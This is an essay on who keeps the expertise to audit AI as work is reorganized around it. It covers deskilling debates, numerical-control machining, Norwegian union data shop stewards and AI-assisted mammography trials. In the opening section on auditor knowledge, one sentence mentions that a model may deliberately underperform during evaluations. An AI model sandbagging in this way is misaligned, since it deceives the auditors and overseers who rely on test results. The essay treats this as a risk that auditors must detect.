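# Who keeps the expertise to audit AI when professional work is reorganized around it

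## What an AI audit requires and what labor-process research says about skill

In an independent audit of an AI system, auditors whom the audited party does not control examine the system, or the organization that builds or runs it, against stated criteria, much as accountants audit a listed company's books. They read records, interview staff, run tests and sign a conclusion. Insurers, hospitals, regulators and others who cannot do the checking themselves then rely on that signed conclusion.

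An outside audit of an AI system works only while people outside the company can tell good work from bad without relying on the system or its maker. Most of them learned to judge by reading X-rays, reviewing contracts or writing software for years before anyone asked them to check somebody else's work. AI systems now do a growing share of that work, so auditing depends on how automation affects the skill of the people around it. Researchers have argued about this effect since the 1970s in studies of the labor process, meaning how people divide, direct and carry out work, including who decides how to do it. The best-known claim in the field is that automation concentrates judgment in small groups and makes everyone else's work routine. Critics dispute how general that is. The dispute matters for auditing because those small groups tend to work inside the company under audit.

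### What an auditor has to know

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, evaluation and auditing of companies that train the most capable models. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system or the organization that operates it. An audit can include both, but it also needs a systematic process, evidence, and a qualified party who gives assurance to others. The paper does not count a company's internal audit department as independent, even if the department has some distance from the product teams. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings does not guarantee independence either, since an auditor who hopes for more work or continued access still has a reason to please the client.

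An independent auditor is useful only if competent, and auditing AI requires three kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of how developers build and test models, including what a test score measures, how test questions can leak into training data, and how a model might deliberately underperform during an evaluation. The second is knowledge of the field in which people use the model, such as medicine, law or programming. The third is skill in examining organizations and their controls, which includes sampling records, tracing decisions to the people who made them, and noticing when people don't follow a written procedure.

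Few people have all of this. Brundage and colleagues call for deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance as a minimum, with domain specialists for particular questions. They expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. ISO/IEC (2025) reached a similar view in its standard for organizations that certify AI management systems, which lists generic and specific technical competence under separate headings and includes a clause on using outside technical experts. BSI, the UK's national standards body, presented the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers.

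An audit can miss a serious failure when the auditors lack clinical knowledge. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), was 0.87, in line with the published result. A radiologist who reviewed the errors then noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on patients with a drain but only 0.77 on those without one, who are more likely to die because they are untreated. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected how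 the model did on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

A statistician with full access to the model could have recomputed the 0.87, found it correct and signed off without asking the question about drains, because nothing in the number would have prompted it.

Software can do part of the radiologist's job. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had an algorithm sort the pneumothorax images into clusters, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one, so the algorithm helped locate the problem. But someone still had to recognize what the images had in common and know why it mattered, and the same method found no useful split in a set of bone X-rays. Hidden failures are still a problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checking a model's results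 by recorded attributes such as age or sex cannot reveal a weakness tied to something that nobody recorded. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models that handle both images and text, which fail on particular diagnoses despite good average results.

The people who review audits may also lack expertise. New York City requires employers who screen candidates with automated tools to commission a yearly bias audit, which compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The city agency that enforces the law reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The state comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had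 not consulted the city's technology office. It had also skipped its own workbook, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from ignorance and how much from haste. Even an audit that complies with the law covers little. Gerchick et al. (2025) studied 116 of these audits and note that some of the auditors themselves say the audits are not holistic evaluations of the tools.

### Braverman's argument

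In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Harry Braverman (1974), who had worked as a coppersmith, pipefitter and steel layout man, set out to refute the common view that modern technology demands ever more skill from the people who work with it. He starts from the premise that a wage buys hours of a person's capacity to work rather than a fixed amount of work, so the employer gains by controlling what happens in those hours.

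Adam Smith had explained that dividing a job makes it faster because workers become more dexterous, lose no time switching tasks, and invent machines for the simplified steps. In 1832 the mathematician Charles Babbage, writing about pin factories, added that it also lowers the wage bill. Someone who makes a whole pin must be skilled enough for the hardest step, and the employer pays that person's rate for the easy steps too. If the job is divided, the employer can pay for each step at the rate for the skill it requires. Braverman later used the example of American meatpacking, where an early account listed over thirty specialties at pay from 16 to 50 cents an hour. The 50-cent men did only the most delicate knife work or split the backbone. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which one needs a 50-cent man and nine need only a 16-cent man. Dividing the job this way costs $1.94 in wages, compared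 with $5.00 if the 50-cent man does it all, even if the work takes ten hours either way.

Babbage's principle explains why an employer would want to split a skilled job, but the employer must first understand the job to split it. Braverman illustrates this with Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management". Taylor had trained as a machinist. As a gang boss at the Midvale steel works, he fought the men under him for two or three years over output, which he put at about a third of what the shop could manage. He blamed management's ignorance, since by his own account the workmen together knew ten times as much as he did. So he set out to collect what they knew. From 1880 he spent 26 years on metal-cutting experiments and ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests. He reduced twelve variables (tool shape, depth of cut, speed and so on) to a slide rule that gave the best settings for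 each job, and from then on his machinists worked to instructions.

Braverman draws three principles from this. Management gathers the workers' traditional knowledge and turns it into rules. It moves planning out of the workshop and into a separate department. It then uses its monopoly of that knowledge to prescribe each task in advance, including the method and the time allowed. Braverman calls the central change the separation of conception from execution, in which one group plans and judges while another carries out instructions. He prefers this phrase to "mental and manual labor" because managers can divide office work the same way, with a few people designing a procedure and many following it. In his account, conception eventually belongs to "ever more limited groups" within management or close to it.

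Braverman wrote about workers and employers, so applying his argument to outside auditors is an inference, though a fairly direct one. If he is right, the people who understand a process best end up working for the party that an auditor has to check. Taylor told a committee of Congress that workmen had the brains to develop a science of their own work, but neither the time nor the money for the experiments. An outside examiner without computing power or access to a model is in much the same position.

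Braverman's argument is stronger on motives than on results. Taylor wanted cheaper machinists and said so. But Braverman's critics have better data than he did on whether employers across many trades got cheaper workers.

### Rival predictions about skill

The main alternative is upgrading, a rise in the skill a job requires after automation. Paul Adler, who studies the management of technology, has made the case for it twice. *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production* (Adler, 2004) cites changes in US occupations over the twentieth century. Farm work fell from 38% of employment in 1900 to 4% in 2000, and machine operatives and laborers from 26% to 12%, while professional and technical jobs rose from 4% to 16%. The share of 17-year-olds who had finished high school rose from 6% to over 80%. Employers kept paying more for educated workers even as the supply grew, which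 is hard to explain if the jobs didn't require the education.

Braverman anticipated much of this. He argued that census categories treat farm laborers as unskilled although many knew a great deal, and count factory operatives as semiskilled merely because they work at a machine. He also argued that longer schooling partly served to keep unemployed young people off the streets. Adler grants that these objections have some merit but thinks they are not sufficient. Studies that directly rate the skill content of jobs find modest upgrading on average, and he knows of none that finds a general decline.

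Braverman's own view was closer to polarization, in which a few jobs gain skill while many others lose it. He argued that average skill can rise while most workers lose skill, and he compared anyone who cites the average to a statistician with one foot in the fire and the other in ice water who reports that he is comfortable. Adler replies that the studies find no meaningful polarization either.

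A last group of researchers expects no single trend. They think the effect on skill depends on local bargaining power, product and labor markets, and which of several workable job designs a manager picks. The mixed record of individual workplaces fits this view. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, cites a review of 197 case studies from 1940 to 1985, some of which support Braverman and some of which contradict him. Adler's own reading is that deskilling is often real in the short term and in particular places, but that skill rises across the whole economy in the long run. The weakness of the bargaining view is that it can explain almost any single result, so testing it requires comparing workplaces that adopted the same tool. Numerically controlled machine tools later made such comparisons possible.

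| Hypothesis | Expected effect of automation | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Most jobs in the trade need less skill | Employers in many workplaces shorten training and hire less qualified people for the same output |
| Upgrading | The typical job needs more skill | Training lengthens for ordinary staff, and employers still pay for it years after the change |
| Polarization | A few jobs gain skill and many lose it | Skill and pay spread apart within one occupation, whatever the average does |
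| Bargaining and management choice | The effect differs between workplaces | The same tool produces skilled jobs in one firm and routine ones in another, in line with union strength, markets or management policy |

The evidence for the twentieth century as a whole favors the upgrading side, but it settles less about auditing. Adler's figures stop in 2000, long before software could draft a contract or write a program. Much of the rise also came from people leaving farms and laboring jobs for offices, and that shift isn't evidence of whether a machinist or a radiologist can still do the work unaided. The two sides measure skill differently. Adler rejects a worker's autonomy as a measure and thinks it reflects nostalgia for the independent craftsman. But some of that autonomy matters for auditing, because an auditor has to reach a judgment without the machine's help, and years of schooling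 are a poor guide to whether someone can.

### Bainbridge's irony, and three kinds of loss

A job can also demand more skill than before while taking away the practice that maintains it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator to watch the controls and take over if something goes wrong. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less readily when they seldom need it, so after some years of watching, a formerly experienced operator may be an inexperienced one. Taking over requires more skill than average, because something has probably failed and the standard responses may not work.

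Watching is no easier, because even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. More fundamentally, the operator has to judge whether the computer decides correctly, which Bainbridge called an impossible task because the company installed the computer to decide faster or better than the operator does.

She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practice on simulators, but admitted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may therefore require the most spending on human training. Her paper is short and rests on a handful of studies, but *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* later reviewed three fields and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and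 more reliable.

An auditor has more time than a plant operator, and can repeat a test or introduce a known fault to see whether a checker finds it. But Bainbridge's argument about where knowledge comes from still applies. She wrote that people learn how a process behaves by working on it and seeing the results, and that they don't retain classroom teaching without practice. She worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

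The word "deskilling" conflates three different losses. A job may come to need less skill, as in Babbage's pin factory. Shorter training and lower hiring requirements would show this. A person may lose a skill they once had, like Bainbridge's operator, which can be checked by testing how well they do the task without the automated tool. Or a newcomer may never acquire the skill because a machine now does the junior tasks that used to teach it.

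These losses can occur separately. Taylor's instructions changed his machinists' job without immediately reducing what they knew. Bainbridge's operator no longer has enough skill for a job that demands more than ever. The newcomer's loss is the hardest to see because older staff keep catching errors, so the results look fine until those staff retire. The remedies also differ. Requiring people to have done a task recently to stay qualified helps someone whose skill is fading, but not someone who never learned it.

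Any trade that has adopted automated tools faces three questions: who exercises judgment once the tool is in use, where newcomers learn that judgment if the easy cases no longer reach them, and who outside the employer or the vendor can check the system. Judgment may stay with the same practitioners or pass to a smaller group of specialists, the vendor's engineers, or nobody in particular. Even a trade that keeps skilled practitioners and trains newcomers well may lack independent auditors, if everyone who understands the system works for its maker or has a financial stake in it. AI already has this problem. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on the most advanced models hold equity in the companies that build them, and that excluding them all could leave too few people to do the audits.

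## Machining after numerical control

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal parts to shape. For most of their history, a skilled machinist guided the cut with cranks and levers, judging its progress by eye, ear and touch. In the 1950s firms began to control the cut with instructions on tape, and later with a computer on the machine. Machining is a good test of Braverman's argument because engineers had two working ways to automate it, one of which depended on the machinist's judgment. Factories in different countries later organized the work around similar machines in opposite ways.

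### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Car factories could automate with single-purpose equipment because they made the same part in huge numbers. Machine tools mostly make small batches of many different parts, so an automatic one had to be easy to reprogram. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) used interviews, company literature and one inventor's files to trace how engineers approached this problem after the Second World War. Wartime work on aiming guns had already produced most of the machinery for turning electrical signals into precise motion, but getting the instructions onto the control tape was harder.

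General Electric (GE), the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947 to automate machine tools. A machinist made the first part in the ordinary way while a recorder stored the machine's motions on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back produced copies of the part, so the skill still came from the machinist.

In numerical control, a programmer started from the drawing, described the part mathematically, and worked out the path of the cutting tool along up to five axes, the independent directions in which the machine can move or tilt. The programmer then broke that path into hundreds or thousands of instructions in a numerical code. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949 and subcontracted most of the research to MIT, where engineers demonstrated a milling machine in 1952. Under record-playback,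 the person who cut the part also decided how to cut it, but under numerical control a programmer who might never have cut metal made that decision. Noble notes that few of the MIT engineers had cut metal themselves.

### Why numerical control won

Much of Noble's explanation is about money. Between 1949 and 1959 the Air Force spent at least $62 million on developing numerical control and getting it into factories. Until 1953 only one machine-tool builder, Giddings and Lewis, had invested its own money. The Air Force had planned to stockpile machine tools that trace a template, but in 1955 the technology's promoters persuaded it to buy numerically controlled ones instead, although the only complete example was in the MIT laboratory. It paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of them at its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Builders competed for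 this business on performance and had no reason to design a cheap machine for an ordinary workshop.

The programming language developed in the same way. APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), which the MIT engineer Douglas Ross devised in 1956, was general enough to handle five axes, so it needed a large computer and mathematically trained programmers. Several aircraft companies already had simpler languages that worked. Their senior managers imposed APT anyway, because the Air Force wanted it and covered the companies' costs through its contracts. Noble thinks the standard held back simpler languages for a decade and shut out firms that could not afford it. Smaller firms made up 83% of the metalworking industry in 1971.

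Noble concedes that record-playback could not have done everything. The Air Force wanted complex four- and five-axis parts, often in difficult materials, that no machinist could cut by hand, so there was no cut to record. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the templates and fixtures that guide a tool or hold a part, and on the wages of the people who made them. The choice was closer for simpler work. Noble says record-playback was at least as reliable and held the same tolerance of a thousandth of an inch, because the machine itself set the limit on accuracy.

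Noble's more contested claim is that managers wanted control over machinists. Machinists led the biggest strike in GE's history in 1946, and GE's engineers began their automation project in secret soon afterwards. Visitors who saw a demonstration of record-playback showed little interest. One said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." A GE engineer who worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left control of speeds, number of cuts and output with the machinist, whereas numerical control gave it to management, "and why shouldn't we have it?"

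The evidence for this motive is thinner than the evidence about money. Much of it comes from interviews Noble conducted decades later with unnamed engineers. In *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a reissue of his 1984 history, he mentions that vital Air Force records had been destroyed before he began his research. He also says he stresses control because other accounts leave it out, which doesn't establish how much it mattered. Cost figures might have helped, but few firms collected them. Companies rarely checked whether a machine had paid for itself, partly because nobody wanted to document a mistake once the machine was installed.

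Japan's experience is a partial test of Noble's argument. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) describes how Japanese builders in the 1960s, with government support, developed cheaper and less precise machines for a home market of mostly small and medium-sized manufacturers. By 1981 they had more than 60% of the world market for computer-controlled lathes, and American builders had about 10%. So the expensive American design was a choice, as Noble argued. But Japanese manufacturers bought numerical control without making parts for the US Air Force, so it must have had commercial advantages too. Record-playback had disappeared by then, and nobody can say how a cheap version would have sold.

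### What operators still had to do

In theory, the operator of a numerically controlled machine loaded a part, pressed start and took it out when the machine finished. Managers expected to hire lower-paid operators, set production targets from the running time of the tape, and stop machinists from holding back output.

Very little of this happened as planned. Programs contained errors, cutters wore down and castings arrived rough. Metal that looked rigid bent slightly in the clamp and sprang back when released, so a flat cut came out curved. One operator of these machines complained that "all you can do automatically on them is produce scrap." Somebody had to stand at the machine to make corrections, and know enough to stop it before it wrecked itself or an expensive part.

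Many manufacturers first put unskilled people on numerically controlled machines. According to Noble, they soon saw their mistake and upgraded the job. Some assigned their best machinists and paid them a premium but kept the lower official grade, presumably hoping the work would eventually get easier. Job grades in those shops would therefore have suggested a decline in skill that had not happened.

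Managers also found it hard to take control of output away from operators. The machines had a dial that let the operator override the programmed cutting rate, and Noble found shops where every dial was set to 70 or 80%. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130%. Others locked the dials and then had trouble producing good parts, because operators also used them to correct for worn tools and bad castings.

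Noble shares Braverman's view of what managers wanted, but says in a footnote that Braverman, writing about numerical control, tended to infer what happened from what managers intended. The criticism seems fair, although Braverman's argument can still be defended. In 1979 less than 2% of American machine tools were numerically controlled, and operators kept their standing largely because the equipment was unreliable and expensive to smash. More dependable machines could remove that reason.

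The supply of new machinists was already in doubt. Managers justified numerically controlled machines by saying that the last generation of skilled men would soon retire, and Noble asked why the same firms had shortened or abolished their apprenticeships. Operators still passed on their skills informally on the job, but that works only while experienced people stay at the machines. Bainbridge had the same worry about former manual operators in chemical plants.

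### Lynn and Kongsberg

In the 1970s, cheap microprocessors put a small computer on the machine itself, an arrangement called computer numerical control (CNC). Operators could now write or correct programs at the machine, so a firm that wanted machinists to program no longer needed record-playback.

At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and the controls were often locked. Managers feared that letting operators edit programs would loosen their control of the shop and upset a tidy system of job grades and wages, while programmers said the operators lacked the training. If a program failed on the second or third shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning.

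The state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg in Norway had roughly as many employees, made similar aircraft parts and turbines, and used the same types of CNC machine. Its operators all learned programming and routinely edited the programs, changing the order of operations, adding or removing steps, and sometimes restructuring the whole program. When a batch was finished, the operator pressed a button to produce a corrected tape, which went into the permanent library once a programmer had approved it. Programmers still dealt with customers and wrote the most complex aircraft work in APT. When asked whether he minded the changes, one programmer said that "the operator knows best." Like most of his colleagues, he had learned to program while working as an operator, so the plant's specialists had developed their judgment at the machines.

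The machines were much the same, so they cannot explain the difference. Noble's interviews suggest that ability was not the main obstacle in America either. Two managers at a Connecticut plant told him that operators could not understand the programming language. He pointed out that operators were already reading the punched tape to spot errors before they reached the cutter, and the managers eventually admitted that they simply didn't want operators to program. Another American company gave a group of operators some training in programming and let them schedule their own work, without foremen or a punch clock. Scrap, absenteeism and turnover fell. The company ended the experiment after a few years, saying that extending it, as the union wanted, would cost too much in bonuses. The union's business agent said that management was losing control of the workforce.

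Kongsberg also differed from Lynn in its ownership, labor law and exceptionally strong local union, and Noble calls it unusual even for Norway. Comparing the two plants shows that both arrangements were workable, but not which of those differences mattered or how many factories resembled either plant.

### Later studies of machinists' jobs

Kelley (1990), in *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, examined the conditions under which machinists got to write programs. The study used a national survey of production managers from 1986 and 1987, covering a random sample of American plants in 21 industries, stratified by size. Kelley used a regression to test whether technology, markets, internal job structures, labor relations and the type of organization predicted who programmed. Technology and product market alone did not determine who did. Small plants belonging to small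 firms offered machinists the greatest opportunities to program, whatever the plants' technical and economic conditions.

The survey's findings fit the view that the effect on skill depends on how managers design the job, though they make workshop size look more important than union power. Size plausibly matters because a tiny workshop cannot keep a separate programming office busy. Dividing a job produces the saving Babbage described only if there is enough of each kind of work to fill someone's day. The survey records what managers said the job included, so it doesn't measure how well the machinists programmed.

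Boustan and colleagues report that Keefe (1991) found machine shops replacing skilled machinists with unskilled machine tenders after adopting CNC. They also report that Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007) found that plants with CNC required more skill from the machine operators they hired. Both findings can be true, because a shop can employ fewer machinists overall and still require more skill from each new operator. Keefe's result supports Braverman on the number of skilled people a shop employs, while the later result supports upgrading within a single occupation.

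Boustan and colleagues themselves measured whole industries, in a paper they revised in 2024. They could not simply compare adopters with non-adopters, since firms that buy new machines may differ in other ways. They started from the mix of tools that each American metal industry owned in 1958, before CNC existed. For each type of tool they then calculated how much of the export value from Japan, Germany and Italy had so far come from computer-controlled models. An industry's exposure to CNC is the average of those shares, weighted by its 1958 mix:

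exposure of an industry in a given year = sum over tool types of (share of the tool in the industry's 1958 stock × CNC share of that tool's exports to date)

Suppose an industry's tools in 1958 were half lathes and half grinding machines by value. If CNC models accounted for 90% of foreign lathe exports to date and 30% of foreign grinder exports, the industry's exposure would be 60%. Foreign exports are useful here because they depend less on what American employers wanted. The table gives the changes associated with 10 percentage points more exposure, about the gap between aircraft and motor vehicles in 1990. The percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates.

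| Outcome in the industry | Change with 10 points more CNC exposure |
|---|---|
| Capital spending | up about 15% |
| Value added per worker | up about 9% |
| Labor's share of value added | down 1.6 percentage points |
| Production workers | down about 11% |
| Total employment | down about 6%, not statistically significant |
| Workers with a high school education or less | down about 14 to 21% |
| College graduates | up about 19% |

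These results look most like polarization. Work moved from the production floor to people with degrees, who were probably programmers, engineers and office staff. That is close to what Braverman expected, although the estimates come from only seven groups of industries.

Workers adapted better than those figures suggest. In the places most exposed to CNC, jobs outside metalworking made up for the job losses. Union members largely escaped them, and some workers went back to college. But the trade still loses knowledge when a machinist moves to another industry, taking along judgment that a metal shop might later need.

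Figures on jobs, hiring and education also cannot show whether a machinist trained on CNC could cut a difficult part by hand or recognize a bad program that the office had approved.

### Kongsberg's data shop steward

Kongsberg's workers could edit programs, but this skill did not help them judge the other systems that management was buying, such as those for production scheduling and inventory. To judge those systems, their union needed someone who understood computers and did not answer to management.

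In 1970, the national congress of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved that the union would carry out its own studies of computer systems wherever employers would not cooperate. Elgsaas and Hegna (2009), in *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions*, recount that the union then worked with Kristen Nygaard, research director at the Norwegian Computing Center, to apply for public research money to build knowledge "at least equal to that which is available to the employers." The committee handling the application met on the premises of the industry's employers' association. The association tried to move the project to a technical institute it preferred, but the union refused. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe the result as the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without the employers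 taking part.

The project ran from 1971 to 1973. At first the researchers wrote papers on planning and control systems, but Nygaard noticed that the shop stewards, the workers' elected representatives, saw little use for them. The steering committee then decided that a report would count as a result only if it led the union to do something. The team wrote a textbook for stewards, and local unions at four plants, including Kongsberg, investigated systems and conditions in their own workplaces with help from outside experts. About 120 people worked on the project's eight reports.

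In 1974 the tire maker Viking-Askim signed what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement. It gave employees rights to information and a role in designing and introducing computer systems. The national union and employer confederations agreed on a similar framework a year later, and the Working Environment Act of 1977 extended the principle to planning and control systems in every Norwegian enterprise. Elgsaas and Hegna credit these measures with a largely peaceful introduction of computers, though Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee and is therefore not neutral.

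At Kongsberg the union created the post of data shop steward and gave it to a former assembly worker. Noble says the steward's job was to learn about each new system early and thoroughly enough to find any features that measured individual performance or monitored the shop floor in ways that restricted the workers. By Noble's account, every new system had such features. The union also assigned a second man to supervise the steward and keep him from becoming a "technical man", captive to the technology or to management and out of touch with the shop floor.

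Much of this resembles an independent audit. The steward examined systems against criteria that management had not written, using training and knowledge that the union had acquired for itself. Unlike an ordinary auditor, he openly represented one side and reported to his fellow workers instead of giving assurance to the public. Someone who spends every day with engineers may come to share their view of what counts as a problem. The second man guarded against this, which a ban on financial ties to management would not do.

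The role still exists in written agreements. *Rammeavtale om teknologisk utvikling og datamaskinbaserte systemer*, between the main employers' confederation (NHO) and the aircraft technicians' union (Norsk Flytekniker Organisasjon), lets employees elect a data shop steward. The steward may see all documentation on the equipment and programs the agreement covers. The employer must provide training and normally pays for outside experts, but the union must reach an understanding with management before consulting them. The main union confederation, LO, has a matching agreement with NHO. LO and NHO's *Protokoll fra forhandlingene om revisjon av Hovedavtalen LO-NHO* (2025) lists the changes for 2026 to 2029, none of which affects the technology agreement.

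Practice falls short of the text. *Hovedavtalen*, a slide presentation by the large Norwegian union Fellesforbundet, covers the data shop steward under the heading "hidden treasures", which suggests that many members don't know about the role. On the union's company visits in 2018, 39% of workplaces reported that union and management met very rarely. Bråten, Andersen and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Norwegian workplaces for *Digitalisering, personvern og tillitsvalgtes medvirkning* (2023). Among those with union or safety representatives, 34% had involved union representatives in decisions about new digital technology, and almost half had involved neither union nor safety representatives. Even after consultation, the employer makes the final decision.

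People also need time to use the right. *English summary of Faforeport 2026:08* (Huseby and Trygstad, 2026), a study of three Norwegian unions, found that about one shop steward in four lacked enough time for the work. *Digitalisation, unions and 'country-effect'* (Lloyd and Payne, 2025) compared food and drink factories in Norway and the UK. In the UK, unions have no statutory right to consultation on technology unless it involves redundancies. Local union strength made more difference in Norway, apparently because unions there had rights that only the strong local ones used.

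Norwegian guidance on workplace AI now addresses the same issues again. The Why Not Lab's *Samstyring av KI på arbeidsplassen*, a checklist of eight themes for shop stewards and employers, starts with openness, procurement and vendor contracts. Vendor contracts matter because a steward's right to see the employer's documentation is of little use if the vendor never gave the employer any.

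## Radiology with AI reading

Two Massachusetts hospitals offer a comparison much like the one between Lynn and Kongsberg. The sociologist Stephen Barley watched both start using CT scanners, which build cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. He followed the doctors who interpret the images (radiologists) and the technologists who run the machines, before the scanners came into use and for nearly nine months afterwards. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells his 1986 study in detail and builds a mathematical model on it.

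The hospital Barley called Suburban hired one radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and transferred in two technologists who didn't. By the end of the third week they were solving problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists new to CT began taking turns in the scanning area. The technologists found that they knew more than these radiologists and discreetly taught them. Some radiologists asked the technologists what a scan showed, although interpreting scans was supposed to be the radiologists' job. The radiologists worried about making a serious mistake, grew hostile, and blamed technologists for faults in the equipment. Eventually they withdrew to their office, and the technologists made the routine scanning decisions alone.

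At Urban, the doctors were the ones who knew CT. The hospital recruited a radiologist with CT experience, paired him with one of its own who had kept up with the research, and staffed the scanner with eight technologists from other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders without explaining them, contradicted themselves, and often took over the controls. The technologists could see no pattern in the orders and kept asking what to do, so the doctors concluded that the technologists weren't trying to learn. Technologists began to make some decisions only after the hospital transferred the four whom the doctors thought least competent and brought in radiologists new to CT, who were willing to ask for help. Even then, doctors made more of the decisions than they did at Suburban.

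Both hospitals introduced the scanner in similar ways, so the technology can't explain the difference. Black and colleagues attribute it to the starting balance of expertise. In their model, the benefits arrive fastest when doctors and technologists know roughly equal amounts about operating the machine. Two hospitals are too few to establish a rule, but Urban shows that people can work beside experts for weeks and learn little because nobody explains the reasons to them. A radiologist whose software gives a risk score without an explanation is in a similar position.

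### Where the AI comes in

AI does some of radiologists' reading for them, whereas CT gave them new images to read. The best evidence on the effects of AI reading comes from breast screening. Radiologists check mammograms (breast X-rays) of women without symptoms for signs of cancer, and recall women with suspicious images for further tests. In many European programs two radiologists read every mammogram, while in American practices one does.

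AI can replace a human reader of mammograms. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) describes an evaluation of Google's software in that role in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). AI can also triage mammograms, sorting them before anyone reads them. In Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a commercial system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In a Spanish trial, no human read the low-risk examinations, which made up about two-thirds of the total. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that cancer detection and recalls each rose by about 15%.

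The third use is prompting, in which the AI marks suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists in the MASAI trial saw both prompts and scores, according to Lund University, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

Triage moves some judgment from the person reading a mammogram to whoever chooses the cutoff score. That person decides, once for everybody, how many people will look at each woman's mammogram. This is a small case of separating conception from execution, although radiologists may well choose the cutoff themselves.

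### Gains in cancer detection

MASAI is the strongest study because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Two American studies compared the same practices before and after they adopted AI. The first, *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025), presented data on more than 500,000 patients. The journal *Radiology* published a version of this study in July 2026, with 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists (Hall, 2026, *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*). In the second, Emily Ambinder's team at Johns Hopkins compared 21,630 mammograms from before AI adoption with 24,520 from after it (Allegretto, *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*).

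| Study | Human readers without AI | Human readers with AI | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | Women recalled, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Two | One or two, depending on the AI's score | 5.0 and 6.4 | 2.0% and 2.2% (first 80,033 women) |
| McCabe, general radiologists | One | One, plus a specialist for some cases | 3.76 and 4.99 | 9.06% and 10.4% |
| Johns Hopkins | One | One | 6.7 and 7.0, not statistically significant | 12.3% and 12.8%, not statistically significant |

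The MASAI figures in the table come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Sánchez also reports that radiologists' reading workload in the trial fell by 44%. The triage rule accounts for a reduction of about that size. If one examination in ten scores 10, radiologists make an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which is 45% fewer.

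Finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that screening has improved, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

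Under the trial's plan, AI-supported reading counted as no worse if its interval-cancer rate was at most 20% higher, and the top of the confidence interval is just inside that limit. So the trial showed that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but did not show that it is better. AusDoc's headline reports a 12% cut, while Allegretto makes the opposite mistake, saying that AI led to more interval cancers being found.

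Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who are correctly not called back for more tests, was 98.5% in both groups. But nobody tested whether the radiologists who used AI could still read as well without it, and the trial's analyses did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

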